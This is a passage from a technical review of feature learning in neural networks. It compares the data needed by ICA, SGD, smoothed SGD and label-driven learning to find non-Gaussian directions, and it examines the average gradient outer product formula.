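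Similar limits hold for other families of algorithms. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) shows that when the first k − 1 moments of the hidden distribution match a Gaussian's, and under mild further conditions, a powerful family of optimisation methods fails with fewer than about d^(k/2) examples. Whitening and symmetry make the first three moments match here, so k = 4 and the limit is again about d². *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, 2025) proves a near-optimal limit for tests that compare a low-degree polynomial of the data with a threshold.

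None of these results rules out every polynomial-time algorithm. *Max vs Min* (Vempala and Xiao, 2014) presents one for ordinary ICA that is supposed to need only slightly more than d examples, but its proof appears to have a gap. The algorithm divides by the average of exp(iu·x), a complex number whose size shrinks exponentially with d for the random vectors u that the proof uses. The proof does not account for how much this division magnifies the sampling error, so it does not establish an exception to the d² limit.

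Auddy and Yuan also give a polynomial-time algorithm for ordinary ICA that needs on the order of d² samples. It estimates the fourth-order cumulants, combines them with random weights into a d × d matrix and takes the matrix's leading singular vector. Repeating this at least d² times and keeping the vector with the largest singular value gives a direction within about 15 degrees of a source. FastICA then needs only about log d iterations to refine it. Restarting FastICA from random directions instead would take exponentially many attempts to find one with a sizeable overlap with a source.

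### How smoothing speeds up SGD

SGD can also reach d² if one smooths the contrast, a technique that Alex Damian and colleagues developed for supervised learning. Instead of evaluating G at w alone, smoothed SGD averages it over the directions

(w + λz)/√(1 + λ²),

where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. All these directions make the same angle with w. The best choice is λ = d^(1/4), which for d = 100 gives an angle of 72 degrees.

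Some of the tilted directions overlap more with v than w does, so the average has a term in α² as well as α⁴ and is less flat near zero. This alone does not explain the improvement, because at the start of training the average slope is weaker than without smoothing, and the squared signal falls by a factor of about λ⁴ = d.

Averaging helps because it can reduce the noise more than the signal. For any one example, the contrast varies across the tilted directions, and averaging cancels much of that variation. The cancellation is stronger for higher-order Hermite terms, because the squared noise from a term of order k falls by a factor of about λ^(2k). With λ = d^(1/4), this factor is λ⁸ = d² for a fourth-order term, so the ratio of squared signal to squared noise improves by a factor of d, and the number of examples needed falls from d³ to d². For a second-order term, the squared noise falls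 only by a factor of d, which just offsets the loss of signal. Increasing λ beyond d^(1/4) does not help, because chance overlaps between the tilted directions then limit how much noise averaging can remove.

Smoothed SGD can therefore succeed with on the order of d² examples only if the contrast function's Hermite expansion also starts at order 4. Log cosh and −exp(−s²/2) both have second-order terms, so smoothed SGD still needs on the order of d³ examples with either one. On whitened data, these terms carry no information about v, but they still vary between examples.

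Ricci and colleagues recommend h₄ as the contrast and describe it as the same as the excess kurtosis, s⁴ − 3, on whitened data. Their averages agree, but at individual points

s⁴ − 3 = h₄(s) + 6h₂(s).

s⁴ − 3 does not meet the condition because it contains a second-order term, 6(s² − 1). Only h₄ does, so anyone using smoothed SGD has to subtract that term from the usual kurtosis contrast to get the benefit.

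In simulations with d = 40 and β = 15, smoothed SGD with h₄ needed on the order of d² examples to find the direction, whereas ordinary SGD with the exponential contrast needed on the order of d³. This agrees with the theory, but the two methods differ in both smoothing and contrast function. Running ordinary SGD with h₄ and smoothed SGD with the exponential contrast would separate the two effects.

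The table lists the leading power of d for each method, without constants or logarithms.

| Method | Examples needed | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | d | 100 |
| Best established polynomial-time methods, including smoothed SGD with h₄ | d² | 10,000 |
| Online SGD | d³ | 1 million |
| FastICA in a single step | d⁴ | 100 million |

The constants can be large (at β = 1, the estimates are 42 million for SGD and 6 billion for FastICA), so the last column is better for comparing methods than for planning an experiment.

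### Several directions at once

A network's first layer learns many filters at once, and even ICA usually looks for more than one direction. In *Learnability and Competition in High-Dimensional Multi-Component ICA*, Genç, Demir and Doğan (2026) extended the analysis of online SGD to a fixed number of non-Gaussian directions. Their algorithm updates one estimate for each direction and makes the estimates perpendicular again after every step.

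If each estimate starts closest to a different direction, the estimates learn almost independently. If two start close to the same direction, only one can reach it, because the estimates must stay perpendicular. The other has to turn towards a different direction, which slows learning. In one simulation with two directions, both estimates started with an overlap of 0.3 with the second direction, but only the first estimate reached it.

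Raising the learning rate also reduces the number of directions the algorithm can find. The number falls in steps, a pattern Genç and colleagues call a staircase, and competition moves the steps to lower rates. The equation for a single direction suggests that, among sources like those in the table of starting values, the algorithm would lose the most nearly Gaussian first.

These simulations provide little information about the search phase. In 1,000 dimensions, a random vector has an overlap of about 0.03 with any given direction, so an estimate that starts at 0.3 skips the hardest part of the search. The theory also describes training over a number of examples proportional to d, with a learning rate that stays fixed as d grows. It shows how estimates interact once they have some signal, but not how many examples they need to get it.

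### What carries over to networks

The theorems of Ricci and colleagues assume that the data have one non-Gaussian direction and a perfectly Gaussian background. They also assume exact whitening, but in practice one has to estimate the covariance matrix from the same limited data. Auddy and Yuan show that their own method keeps its rate if half the data is used for whitening and the other half for ICA. Networks usually train on unwhitened images.

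The proofs also require the planted variable to have light tails, as a coin flip does. This excludes a Laplace variable, and the edge filters that ICA finds in photographs also have heavy-tailed projections. In simulations, Ricci and colleagues replaced the coin flip with a Laplace variable and saw the same overall pattern for FastICA, with larger fluctuations, so the assumption of light tails may be stricter than necessary. The assumption of a Gaussian background is probably a more serious limitation, because photographs have many non-Gaussian directions. On ImageNet patches, FastICA made no progress with 2d examples but found a non-Gaussian direction with 2d², far fewer examples than the theory suggests it needs.

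Having many neurons reduces the number of examples needed, but only by a constant factor. If 64 filters start at random in 100 dimensions, the best of them has an overlap of about 0.26 with the planted direction, compared with a typical overlap of 0.1. By the equation for online SGD, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the starting overlap, so that filter would need about 45 times fewer. The best overlap among a fixed number of filters still shrinks as 1/√d, so the number of examples still grows as d³.

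The timing of training in AlexNet is compatible with d³ scaling, but also with many other theories, so it cannot settle whether this one applies. An 11 × 11 filter with three colours has d = 363 weights, so d³ is about 48 million. The network applies each filter at roughly 3,000 positions, so 16,000 images provide that many patches. The kurtosis of the first-layer projections rose later, between about 128,000 and 1.3 million images. This delay does not rule out d³ scaling, because neighbouring patches overlap and so are not independent examples, and the constant in front of d³ could easily be 10 or 100.

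The theory is more useful to premise 3 for explaining specifically why learning from higher-order statistics can be slow. A random filter starts with almost no overlap with the non-Gaussian direction, and the noisy ICA model has no signal below the fourth order, because whitening removes the second-order signal and the symmetry of the coin flip rules out a third-order one. The same limits apply to a network only if it has to find its features this way. Any lower-order signal, from the covariance of the inputs or from the labels, could shorten the search phase.

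## How pairwise statistics guide the search for higher-order ones

FastICA finds non-Gaussian directions in photographs with far fewer examples than it needs on the noisy ICA model, and image classifiers form edge filters within roughly their first pass through ImageNet. The main proposed explanation is that a few directions in photographs have much more variance than the rest, so PCA and SGD can find them quickly. If these directions overlap with the non-Gaussian ones, the rest of the search is much shorter.

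### FastICA on photographs

To test whether FastICA has a search phase on real data, Ricci and colleagues ran it on ImageNet patches from twenty random starting directions and tracked the average contrast on held-out patches. The average stayed near its starting value with 2d training patches but changed clearly from the start with 2d². On the noisy ICA model, by contrast, d² examples had not been enough.

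Neither skewness nor heavy tails can fully explain the difference. FastICA's usual contrasts are insensitive to skewness, and using a heavy-tailed Laplace variable did not change how the requirement grows with d, although its larger fluctuations might let FastICA succeed early by chance.

The remaining possible explanation that Ricci and colleagues discuss is that photographs are simply more non-Gaussian. They projected patches onto Gabor filters found by FastICA and divided the fourth moment of these projections by the fourth moment along a random direction. For a pure Laplace variable, this ratio would be 6/3 = 2. For photographs, it tended towards a larger value as the patches got wider, though the estimates converged slowly. Differences in contrast between patches inflate the fourth moment in every direction, so their effect largely cancels in the ratio.

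Strong non-Gaussianity alone is probably not enough. With the kurtosis contrast, a few steps of FastICA need roughly 15d³/κ² examples to find a single direction with excess kurtosis κ. For d = 100 and κ = 10, the average excess kurtosis for Bell and Sejnowski's ICA filters, that is 150,000 examples, compared with 20,000 for 2d².

But photographs have many non-Gaussian directions, and FastICA only has to find one of them. If all 100 directions had an excess kurtosis of 10, a random start would have an overlap of about 0.28 with the nearest, instead of the 0.1 typical for a single direction. By the same estimate, a few thousand examples would then be enough. This could explain the success with 2d² examples in moderate dimensions, but not in very high ones, because the number of examples needed still grows almost as fast as d³.

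### Searching within the principal subspace

Practitioners usually shorten the search by using PCA to keep only the leading principal components, then whitening the data and running ICA within that subspace. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt note in *Reduce and Conquer*, a July 2025 workshop paper, that people often keep a quarter of the original D dimensions. This reduces the number of examples needed by a constant factor. If FastICA needs d⁴ examples in d dimensions, reducing d from D to D/4 divides that number by 256, but it still grows as D⁴.

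They therefore kept a fixed number of components, regardless of D. On ImageNet, FastICA in this small subspace still found directions that were non-Gaussian in the full image space. They also built a synthetic "subspace model", in which the non-Gaussian direction lies within the principal subspace. They proved that, in this model, FastICA recovers the most non-Gaussian direction from a number of examples proportional to D.

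A rough calculation explains the linear growth. In a patch of 4,096 pixels, a random vector has an overlap of about 0.016 with the hidden direction. Within a ten-component subspace that contains this direction, a random vector has an overlap of about 0.32, regardless of patch size. The number of examples needed for the ICA step therefore depends on the ten dimensions and not on D. Only the PCA step depends on D, and it needs a number of examples proportional to D when the leading variances exceed the rest by a fixed factor.

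PCA narrows the search to the subspace spanned by the leading components. The hidden direction can be any combination of those components, so PCA alone cannot identify it, and kurtosis is used to choose a direction within the subspace.

The method can only find features that lie in the subspace. For photographs, the leading components are smooth waves, and ten of them cannot add up to a pattern much narrower than a third of the patch. Searching within a fixed number of components can therefore explain how ICA finds broad edges, but not how it finds the thin edge detectors that Bell and Sejnowski obtained by keeping every dimension.

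Ricci and colleagues also looked for this sequence in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The networks converged to the principal subspace of the image patches before or while they found non-Gaussian directions. This would be expected if a network first used variance to narrow its search, but it could also be a side effect of training. Each SGD update to a first-layer filter is a weighted sum of input patches, and these patches lie mostly in their principal subspace, so the weights would move toward that subspace whether or not it helped.

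### The effect of the power spectrum

A better test is to remove the differences in variance and see whether learning slows down. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, did this with photographs of textures. They trained fully connected two-layer networks to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, using three versions of the data:

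- the original patches;
- patches with every Fourier amplitude set to one, which leaves only the phases;
- patches in which the lace had the amplitudes of the cotton, so that the classes differed only in their phases but kept a natural spectrum, with most of the variance at low frequencies.

The networks started learning much sooner with shared natural amplitudes than with flat ones, although the shared amplitudes gave no information about the class. The same happened with a ResNet18 trained on ten broad classes of ImageNet, and with classes from CIFAR-100. All the images had the same overall magnitude, so larger inputs do not explain the difference.

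The comparison between flat and shared amplitudes changes only the spectrum, so it is good evidence that variance speeds up learning from higher-order statistics. To explain this speedup, Ricci and colleagues built a synthetic task. They start from Gaussian data with a translation-invariant covariance, change the phase φ of one frequency to φ + ε sin φ, and add a random number of quarter turns to it. The quarter turns leave the covariance unchanged. The altered data are non-Gaussian only in the plane spanned by the sine and cosine waves of that frequency. A single neuron has to distinguish them from the unaltered data.

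Ricci and colleagues prove that online SGD again needs about d³ examples when all directions have variance one. If the altered frequency instead has variance c, its contribution to any projection grows by a factor of √c, so its fourth-order signal grows by a factor of c². For d = 10,000, a random neuron has an overlap α of about 0.01, so the signal α⁴ is about 10⁻⁸. With c = √d = 100, the signal becomes about 10⁻⁴, or α², which is as large as the signal from a difference in covariance would be.

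They conclude that the number of examples needed should fall from about d³ to little more than d, but this is a conjecture because they did not calculate how random fluctuations affect SGD on these data. In a simulation with d = 300, SGD first learned the whole principal subspace. It then lost the components that did not help with the task and kept the two waves with the altered phase. The whole process took fewer than d³ steps.

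The factor c² also weakens the fourth-order signal of low-variance features, by a hundredfold when the variance is 0.1. In photographs variance falls with frequency, so a network should find coarse edges before fine ones. AlexNet's filters did begin as rough Gabor shapes and sharpen later, which fits this prediction, but many other accounts of training would predict the same.

### Correlated latent variables

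A high-variance direction can also help when the non-Gaussian direction has no extra variance of its own. Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, studied this with data that contain one direction of each kind:

x = √β₁ g u + S(√β₂ ν v + z).

Here u and v are fixed perpendicular unit vectors, g is a standard Gaussian variable, ν is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and z is Gaussian noise. The matrix S whitens the part in brackets, as in the noisy ICA model. The data are therefore Gaussian with high variance along u, and non-Gaussian with variance one along v. The latent variables g and ν may be independent or correlated, for example when ν is the sign of g.

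A single neuron learns to distinguish these data from pure Gaussian noise. Its weight vector w has length one, with overlaps αᵤ = w·u and αᵥ = w·v. While both overlaps are small, and ignoring the noise of individual examples, they approximately follow

dαᵤ/dt = 2pαᵤ + qαᵥ

dαᵥ/dt = qαᵤ + 4rαᵥ³ − 2pαᵤ²αᵥ.

The coefficient p measures the signal from the variance along u, and r measures the signal from the fourth cumulant along v. The coefficient q is positive when the latent variables are positively correlated and zero when they are independent.

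In the first equation, αᵤ grows in proportion to itself, so it escapes the search phase quickly. If q is zero, only the cubic term drives αᵥ. The last term pushes αᵥ back, because a vector of fixed length that turns towards u has to turn away from other directions. A positive q adds a term proportional to αᵤ, so αᵥ rises along with αᵤ.

Suppose d = 10,000, both overlaps start at 0.01, p and r are 1, and q is 0.1. The correlation term contributes 0.001 to the growth of αᵥ, and the other two terms together contribute 0.000002. After a while αᵥ settles at about 5% of αᵤ. That fraction does not depend on d, so once αᵤ is large, αᵥ is far above the level of a random guess.

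Bardone and Goldt formalize this picture in theorems about online SGD. The table shows how the number of examples needed to find v depends on the learning rate, omitting constant and logarithmic factors.

| Latent variables | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | At least d³ | More than d, with nothing proved beyond that |
| Positively correlated | d² | d |

The main result, a fall from d³ to about d steps, compares two different learning rates. When both cases use the low rate, the proven fall is from d³ to d². The high rate works best for correlated data, but at that rate the proof for independent latent variables covers only about d steps, after which the randomness of the updates becomes too large to control.

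The positive result also assumes that αᵤ and αᵥ start with the same sign, which happens in half of all runs. Bardone and Goldt suspect that this condition may be essential for a single neuron, but the simplified equations suggest that opposite signs would usually cause only a delay. In the example above, if the overlap with v started at −0.01 and the overlap with u at 0.01, the correlation term would push the overlap with v past zero by the time the overlap with u reached about 0.2. Opposite signs caused no problem in their simulations with wide two-layer networks, presumably because some neurons always start with matching signs.

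Correlated latent variables put v into the covariance matrix, which could make the task easy. In the main simulation, where β₁ = 5, β₂ = 10 and ν is the sign of g, the leading principal component has an overlap of about 0.29 with v. During training, Bardone and Goldt also tested the network on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance, to check whether it was learning anything more than covariance. Its performance on the real and the Gaussian data separated after about 10,000 steps, compared with more than a million when the latent variables were independent. The covariance thus gave the network an early overlap with v, which let it learn from the higher-order statistics much sooner.

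Photographs probably contain correlations of this kind. If u is a principal component with variance c, the projections onto u and any other vector v have covariance c(u·v), so they are correlated whenever v is not orthogonal to u. The principal components of photographs are close to waves, and a Gabor filter is a sum of waves of similar frequency, so the projection onto a Gabor filter must be correlated with the projections onto several components.

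In this example, u and v are not perpendicular, unlike in the synthetic model. Bardone and Goldt state that tilting u towards v does not speed up learning if the latent variables stay independent. This is surprising, because u would then be the leading principal component, and a neuron that learned u would automatically overlap with v.

### The order in which networks learn statistics

If variance helps a network find non-Gaussian directions, the network should respond to pairwise statistics first. The size of the signals at the start of training also suggests this. A difference in means between two classes contributes a signal proportional to the overlap α, a difference in covariance contributes one proportional to α², and a difference in fourth cumulants contributes one proportional to α⁴. At α = 0.01, these factors are 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸.

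To test whether a network learns pairwise statistics before higher-order ones, researchers make Gaussian copies of a dataset, which have the same means and covariances as the original but no higher-order structure. They train the network on the real images and test it on both during training. As long as it does equally well on the two, its performance depends on nothing beyond pairwise statistics.

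Bardone and Goldt trained a two-layer network on CIFAR-10 and compared its loss on the real images with its loss on two copies of the dataset, one matching only the mean of each class and the other also matching the covariance. The loss on the real images separated from the loss on the first copy and then, smoothly and soon after, from the loss on the second. On synthetic data with independent latent variables, the same network's loss went through long plateaus before the network learned each new kind of statistic. Correlating the latent variables removed the plateaus and gave a curve much like the one for CIFAR-10. This is the main evidence that the mechanism matters for real images, but it is indirect, because other kinds of structure could also smooth the curve.

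Higher-order statistics are still essential for good final performance. Bardone and Goldt cite a 2023 study by Maria Refinetti and colleagues, who found that removing higher-order cumulants from the CIFAR-10 training data lowered test accuracy by up to 65% in DenseNets, ResNets and vision transformers.

The same order appears in networks that train without class labels. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images and can then generate new images by starting from pure noise. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained one on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 steps, it removed noise equally well from the real images and their Gaussian copies, and after that it did better on the real images. They saw the same sequence with CelebA, a set of face photographs. They also cite work from 2024 by Nora Belrose and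 colleagues and by Riccardo Rende and colleagues that shows the same order in models trained to predict the next token of a text, so it does not seem to depend on images either.

Bardone and colleagues then analysed a single-neuron denoiser on data with one high-variance direction and one non-Gaussian direction. It needs the same number of examples as in classification. Learning the high-variance direction takes little more than d examples. Learning the non-Gaussian direction takes at least d³ if the latent variables are independent and the learning rate is low, but little more than d if the latent variables are positively correlated. The researchers note that even a reduction from d³ to d² would not fully explain how soon the real network began to outperform its score on the Gaussian copies.

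Their theorem fixes the length of the weight vector at one, as ICA does. Bardone and colleagues prove that without this constraint, the weights shrink towards zero for many activation functions and never align with the non-Gaussian direction. In simulations, wide two-layer ReLU networks avoided this problem, but narrow ones did not. The single-neuron theory therefore predicts the order of learning better than it predicts whether a practical network will succeed.

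In *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026) varied the higher-order statistics directly. They passed Gaussian numbers through a sum of Hermite polynomials and adjusted the coefficients to change the skewness and kurtosis of the result. They then trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden neurons to distinguish this data from Gaussian noise. Early in training, the network did equally well on the data and on a Gaussian copy, but later it did better on the data. They got the same result when they fitted the generator to pictures of T-shirts from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing.

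Üre and colleagues have less control over the cumulants than they state. They argue that some choice of coefficients will match any set of target cumulants, but no distribution can have, for example, a variance of one and an excess kurtosis of −3. Changing a higher coefficient also changes the variance. These problems do not affect the comparison between the data and their Gaussian copies, because each copy has the same mean and covariance as the data it replaces. The experiments support the order of learning, but they cannot show how the timing depends on any one cumulant.

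The Fourier experiments by Ricci and colleagues provide a check that does not rely on Gaussian copies. They trained a classifier on the original cotton and lace patches and tested it on patches whose phases were swapped between the classes. At first the classifier did about as well on these as on normal patches, so it was relying on amplitudes. As training continued, it did worse on the swapped patches than on normal ones, because it had begun to use phases.

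All of these tests measure the output of a whole network, so they show when that output begins to depend on higher-order statistics, but not which layer causes this. A first-layer filter could start to turn towards a non-Gaussian direction before the turn affects the output.

### What whitening removes

The results on timing change how variance and kurtosis are related in premise 2. In these models, PCA waves and ICA filters belong to successive stages of one process, so they need not be rival accounts of what a first layer learns. Variance first brings the weights near a non-Gaussian direction, and higher-order statistics then pull them towards it. Evidence that a network responds to variance early in training is therefore compatible with the comparison to ICA.

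ICA whitens its data, which creates a problem for it as a model of how quickly networks learn. Whitening all dimensions of Bardone and Goldt's data would remove both the extra variance along u and the covariance between the two directions, so p and q would be zero in the overlap equations. The correlation between g and ν would remain only in fourth-order terms, which are as weak at the start as the signal from v itself, so the search would again take about d³ examples.

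The thresholds of d³ and d⁴ thus describe a search from which the experimenter has removed the most useful clues. They apply to a network only to the extent that its inputs are white or its non-Gaussian features have nothing to do with its high-variance directions. For networks trained on ordinary photographs, premise 3 needs a different comparison, with ICA in the form that practitioners use. PCA there selects a subspace before whitening, so the method does use variance, but only once and with a sharp cut-off. SGD can keep using it throughout training. (PCA can also serve at every layer, as in the network of Passi and colleagues.)

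Whitening also has a benefit. In unwhitened data, high variance attracts a neuron whether or not there is a non-Gaussian direction nearby. When the latent variables are independent, the neuron in the overlap equations turns towards u, which is Gaussian, and the growth of αᵤ keeps αᵥ small. Whitening removes this bias by giving every direction the same variance, so ICA no longer favours broad edge filters over thin, low-variance ones.

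One could test how much this matters for Gabor filters by training AlexNet on whitened ImageNet images and tracking the kurtosis of its first-layer projections. If variance guides the search, the sharp rise in kurtosis between 1,000 and 10,000 steps should come later, and the filters should include more fine detail. The experiments with flattened amplitudes are similar, but they tracked the test loss rather than the filters.

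## What labels add to the statistics of the inputs

ICA uses only the inputs, so it returns the same filters whatever the task. AlexNet and most of the other networks in the comparison learn from labels, and labels can make a direction worth learning even when the inputs are Gaussian in every direction.

### Learning a direction from Gaussian inputs

The simplest example is the single-index model. Each input x consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the label y depends on x only through one projection, z = v·x, where v is an unknown unit vector. The distribution of the inputs is the same in every direction, so ICA can't find v, however much data it has.

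With labels, v can be easy to find. If y = z, the average of yx over the data tends to v. For d = 100 and 10,000 examples, this average has an overlap of about 0.995 with v after rescaling to length one. Non-Gaussian inputs are therefore not necessary for feature learning, and premise 2 can hold only for some tasks. (Ingrosso and Goldt's control networks also learned features from Gaussian images, although those features were waves.)

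Deep linear networks show how this works with several layers. They have no nonlinear functions, so the output is W_L…W₁x, where L is the number of layers. If the inputs are white and the loss is the squared error, training depends on the data only through the covariances between inputs and labels. In 2014 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out how such networks learn over time. In a two-layer network that starts with small, suitably aligned weights, the strength u of the link between an input direction and an output direction follows

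du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where s is the strength of that link in the data. Starting from u = 0.001, a link with s = 2 reaches half its final strength at t = 1.9, and one with s = 0.5 takes until t = 6.2. The network learns the directions that best predict the labels first, whether or not they are non-Gaussian.

In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) trained linear networks of several depths with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each input was ten Gaussian numbers, and its five labels were random linear functions of the input. After training, the first layer's weights W₁ approximately satisfied W₁ᵀW₁ = (W*ᵀW*)^(1/L), where W* is the true map from inputs to labels and L is the number of layers. The five labels can depend on only five of the ten input dimensions, so by this formula the first layer ignores the other five.

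A label like y = z² − 1 has zero covariance with every input, so only a nonlinear network can learn from it. The number of examples the network needs depends on the label.

### The generative exponent

For a single-index model, the information exponent is the first k for which the average of y hₖ(z) is not zero. The label y = h₄(z) has exponent 4, so online SGD on the squared error needs about d³ examples, as it does on the noisy ICA model.

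But v can be found more easily by keeping only the examples with labels above 3. The polynomial h₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3 exceeds 3 only when z² is greater than 6, so these examples make up about 1.4% of the total. Their variance is 7.8 along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. PCA on these examples therefore finds v, and the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to d.

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) generalises this idea. The paper defines the generative exponent as the first k for which the average of hₖ(z) among examples with the same label is nonzero for some labels. This equals the lowest information exponent achievable by replacing y with a function of y. The paper proves that broad classes of polynomial-time algorithms need about d^(k/2) examples when this exponent k is above 2, and it gives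 an algorithm that succeeds with about that many.

| Label | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Examples needed in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | d |
| h₃(z) | 3 | 1 | d |
| h₄(z) | 4 | 2 | d |
| z times independent Gaussian noise | None | 2 | d |
| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d² |

In the fourth row, the average label is zero for every z, so the label is uncorrelated with any function of z. But y² is correlated with z², because the average of y² for a given z is z².

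SGD can transform labels without being programmed to do so if it uses the same examples more than once. The first update on an example shifts w by a multiple of yx. When SGD uses the example again, w·x has shifted by an amount proportional to y, and the activation function turns this shift into a nonlinear function of y. The *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) describes data reuse in this way. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) shows that if the label is a polynomial in z, some power of the label has an information exponent of 1 or 2. For example, if y = h₃(z), the average of yz is 0 but the average of y³z is 324.

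According to *Repetita Iuvant* (2024), repeating data reduces the number of examples needed to order d for h₃ and d log d for h₄. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) notes that the best known bounds on the squared loss for gradient flow still depend on the information exponent, even though gradient flow uses the full dataset throughout training.

### Why labels do not make noisy ICA easy

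Székely and colleagues turned the noisy ICA model into a classification task. Inputs labelled y = 1 come from the whitened data with a hidden direction v, and inputs labelled y = −1 are pure Gaussian noise.

Transforming these labels does not help, because each label y is either 1 or −1. Any function of y therefore has the form a + by, which only shifts and rescales the label. Selecting examples by label leaves one of the two classes, and each class has the same mean, covariance and third-order statistics as a standard Gaussian. With equal numbers in each class, the first useful term is the average of y h₄(v·x), which is half the excess kurtosis along v. The polynomial-time limit therefore stays at about d² examples.

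Binary labels do not by themselves make a task hard. In a single-index model where y is the sign of z, the average of yz is 0.80, so a first-order signal is available from the start.

Székely and colleagues tested this with two-layer ReLU networks that had 5d hidden neurons. The networks learned the noisy ICA task with on the order of d² examples per class, but not with on the order of d. When the hidden direction instead had extra variance and the data were not whitened, on the order of d examples per class were enough. They also tested random features, which keeps the first layer at its random starting values and trains only the output weights. With on the order of d² examples per class, this method learned the variance task but did no better than guessing on noisy ICA.

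These results support premise 3 for tasks in which the labels add no lower-order signal. Labels for ordinary image classes do add a lower-order signal, because the classes differ in their means and covariances.

### The average gradient outer product

If labels matter, one would like to predict which features a given task will produce. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose that a network gives most weight to the inputs that most affect its output. For a layer with weight matrix W, their formula is

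WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σₚ ∇f(hₚ) ∇f(hₚ)ᵀ,

where hₚ is the layer's input for example p, and ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to that input. The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). On the diagonal, the formula compares the sum of squared weights attached to an input with the average squared sensitivity of the output to that input. Later versions raise the AGOP to a power, often ½.

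Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85. For four tasks on CelebA face photographs, such as detecting smiles or neckties, the first-layer correlations were between 0.970 and 0.998, and the leading eigenvectors highlighted the relevant part of the image.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because W appears on both sides. By the chain rule, the first layer's AGOP equals W₁ᵀMW₁, where M is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to the hidden neurons' weighted sums. With a single hidden neuron, M is a number, so the two sides are proportional for any weights. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) reports that in one five-layer linear network, with the AGOP raised to the power 1/5,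 the cosine similarity between the two sides was 0.915 before training and 1.000 afterwards.

An experiment that altered the images gives better evidence that the task selects the features. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick, and its weights and AGOP both highlighted the eyes. Accuracy on the test photographs was 90.8%. It fell by only 3.7 percentage points when everyone's lips were replaced with the same person's, but by 27.2 points when the eyes were replaced. Presumably people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too. ICA could not single out the eyes for this task, since it would return the same filters from these photographs whether the labels marked lipstick, smiles or neckties.

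In *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023), Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied the formula to image patches. In networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, most correlations were above 0.9. They also used the AGOP to train a kernel machine, which makes predictions from the similarity between examples and normally learns no features. Trained on photographs of house numbers, it developed edge detectors, which also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs.

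They conclude that the AGOP is the mathematical origin of edge detectors in convolutional networks. This goes too far, because WᵀW, like Guth and Ménard's eigenvectors, doesn't determine the individual filters. On two pixels, the localised filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same WᵀW as the spread-out filters (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. A layer of Gabor filters and a layer of waves can satisfy the formula equally well, so the formula can't explain why AlexNet learns Gabor filters rather than waves. The edge detectors also worked on a different dataset, which suggests that they depend little on the task.

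### Where the formula fails

Tansley and colleagues prove that in linear networks with L layers, the formula holds with the power 1/L, either exactly or increasingly closely during training, depending on the starting weights and weight decay. They also give a nonlinear counterexample, the function max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0), with inputs spread equally over the four quadrants. A network with two hidden neurons can represent this function with W equal to the identity matrix, but the AGOP has non-zero off-diagonal entries because both inputs are positive a quarter of the time. No power of the AGOP removes these entries. The failure is mild, since the two matrices still have a cosine similarity of 0.89, or 0.97 when the AGOP is raised to the power ½.

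Boix-Adsera and colleagues found a much larger failure when they trained a network to compute 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ on data in which all but about one in 100,000 inputs were (1, 1, 0, 0). At (1, 1, 0, 0), the output responds only to x₁ and x₂, so they dominate the AGOP. Fitting the rare inputs still requires larger weights for x₃ and x₄, because their product has a coefficient fifty times as large. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP was below 0.068.

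Their alternative starts from the fact that the gradient is zero once training has converged. With weight decay of strength λ, this means that

λW = −(1/n) Σₚ δₚhₚᵀ,

where δₚ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's weighted sums. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives a formula for WᵀW, which had a cosine similarity of 0.994 in the counterexample. In networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, it generally fitted better than the AGOP at the end of training, although on CIFAR-10 it fitted poorly for most of the time before that.

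In the first layer, hₚ is the input itself, so every filter is a weighted sum of training inputs. The labels affect the weights through δₚ. A filter can therefore reflect both the task and the statistics of the inputs. The practical question is how much the filter would change with different labels.

### Random labels and self-supervision

Random labels remove the task but leave the images unchanged. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) prove in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that training on random labels aligns the covariance of the first-layer weights with that of the data, if the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and the starting weights favour no direction. When the variances along the principal components all differ, this alignment means that the principal components of the data are also eigenvectors of the weight covariance. The proof uses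 the fact that reflecting the data along a principal component leaves their distribution unchanged, and random labels cannot break this symmetry.

Maennel and colleagues trained a small network with 256 convolutional filters on CIFAR-10. With both real and random labels, the filters stayed much more closely aligned with the data than with randomly chosen axes. The comparison with random axes is essential because untrained weights with equal variance in every direction count as aligned with any data. They explain the result for real labels by noting that a small patch, such as 3 × 3 pixels, is almost independent of the image's label.

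The alignment also had practical value. Maennel and colleagues sampled a network's starting weights, one layer at a time, from distributions with covariances based on the data, and then trained the network on real CIFAR-10 labels. The table gives its accuracy.

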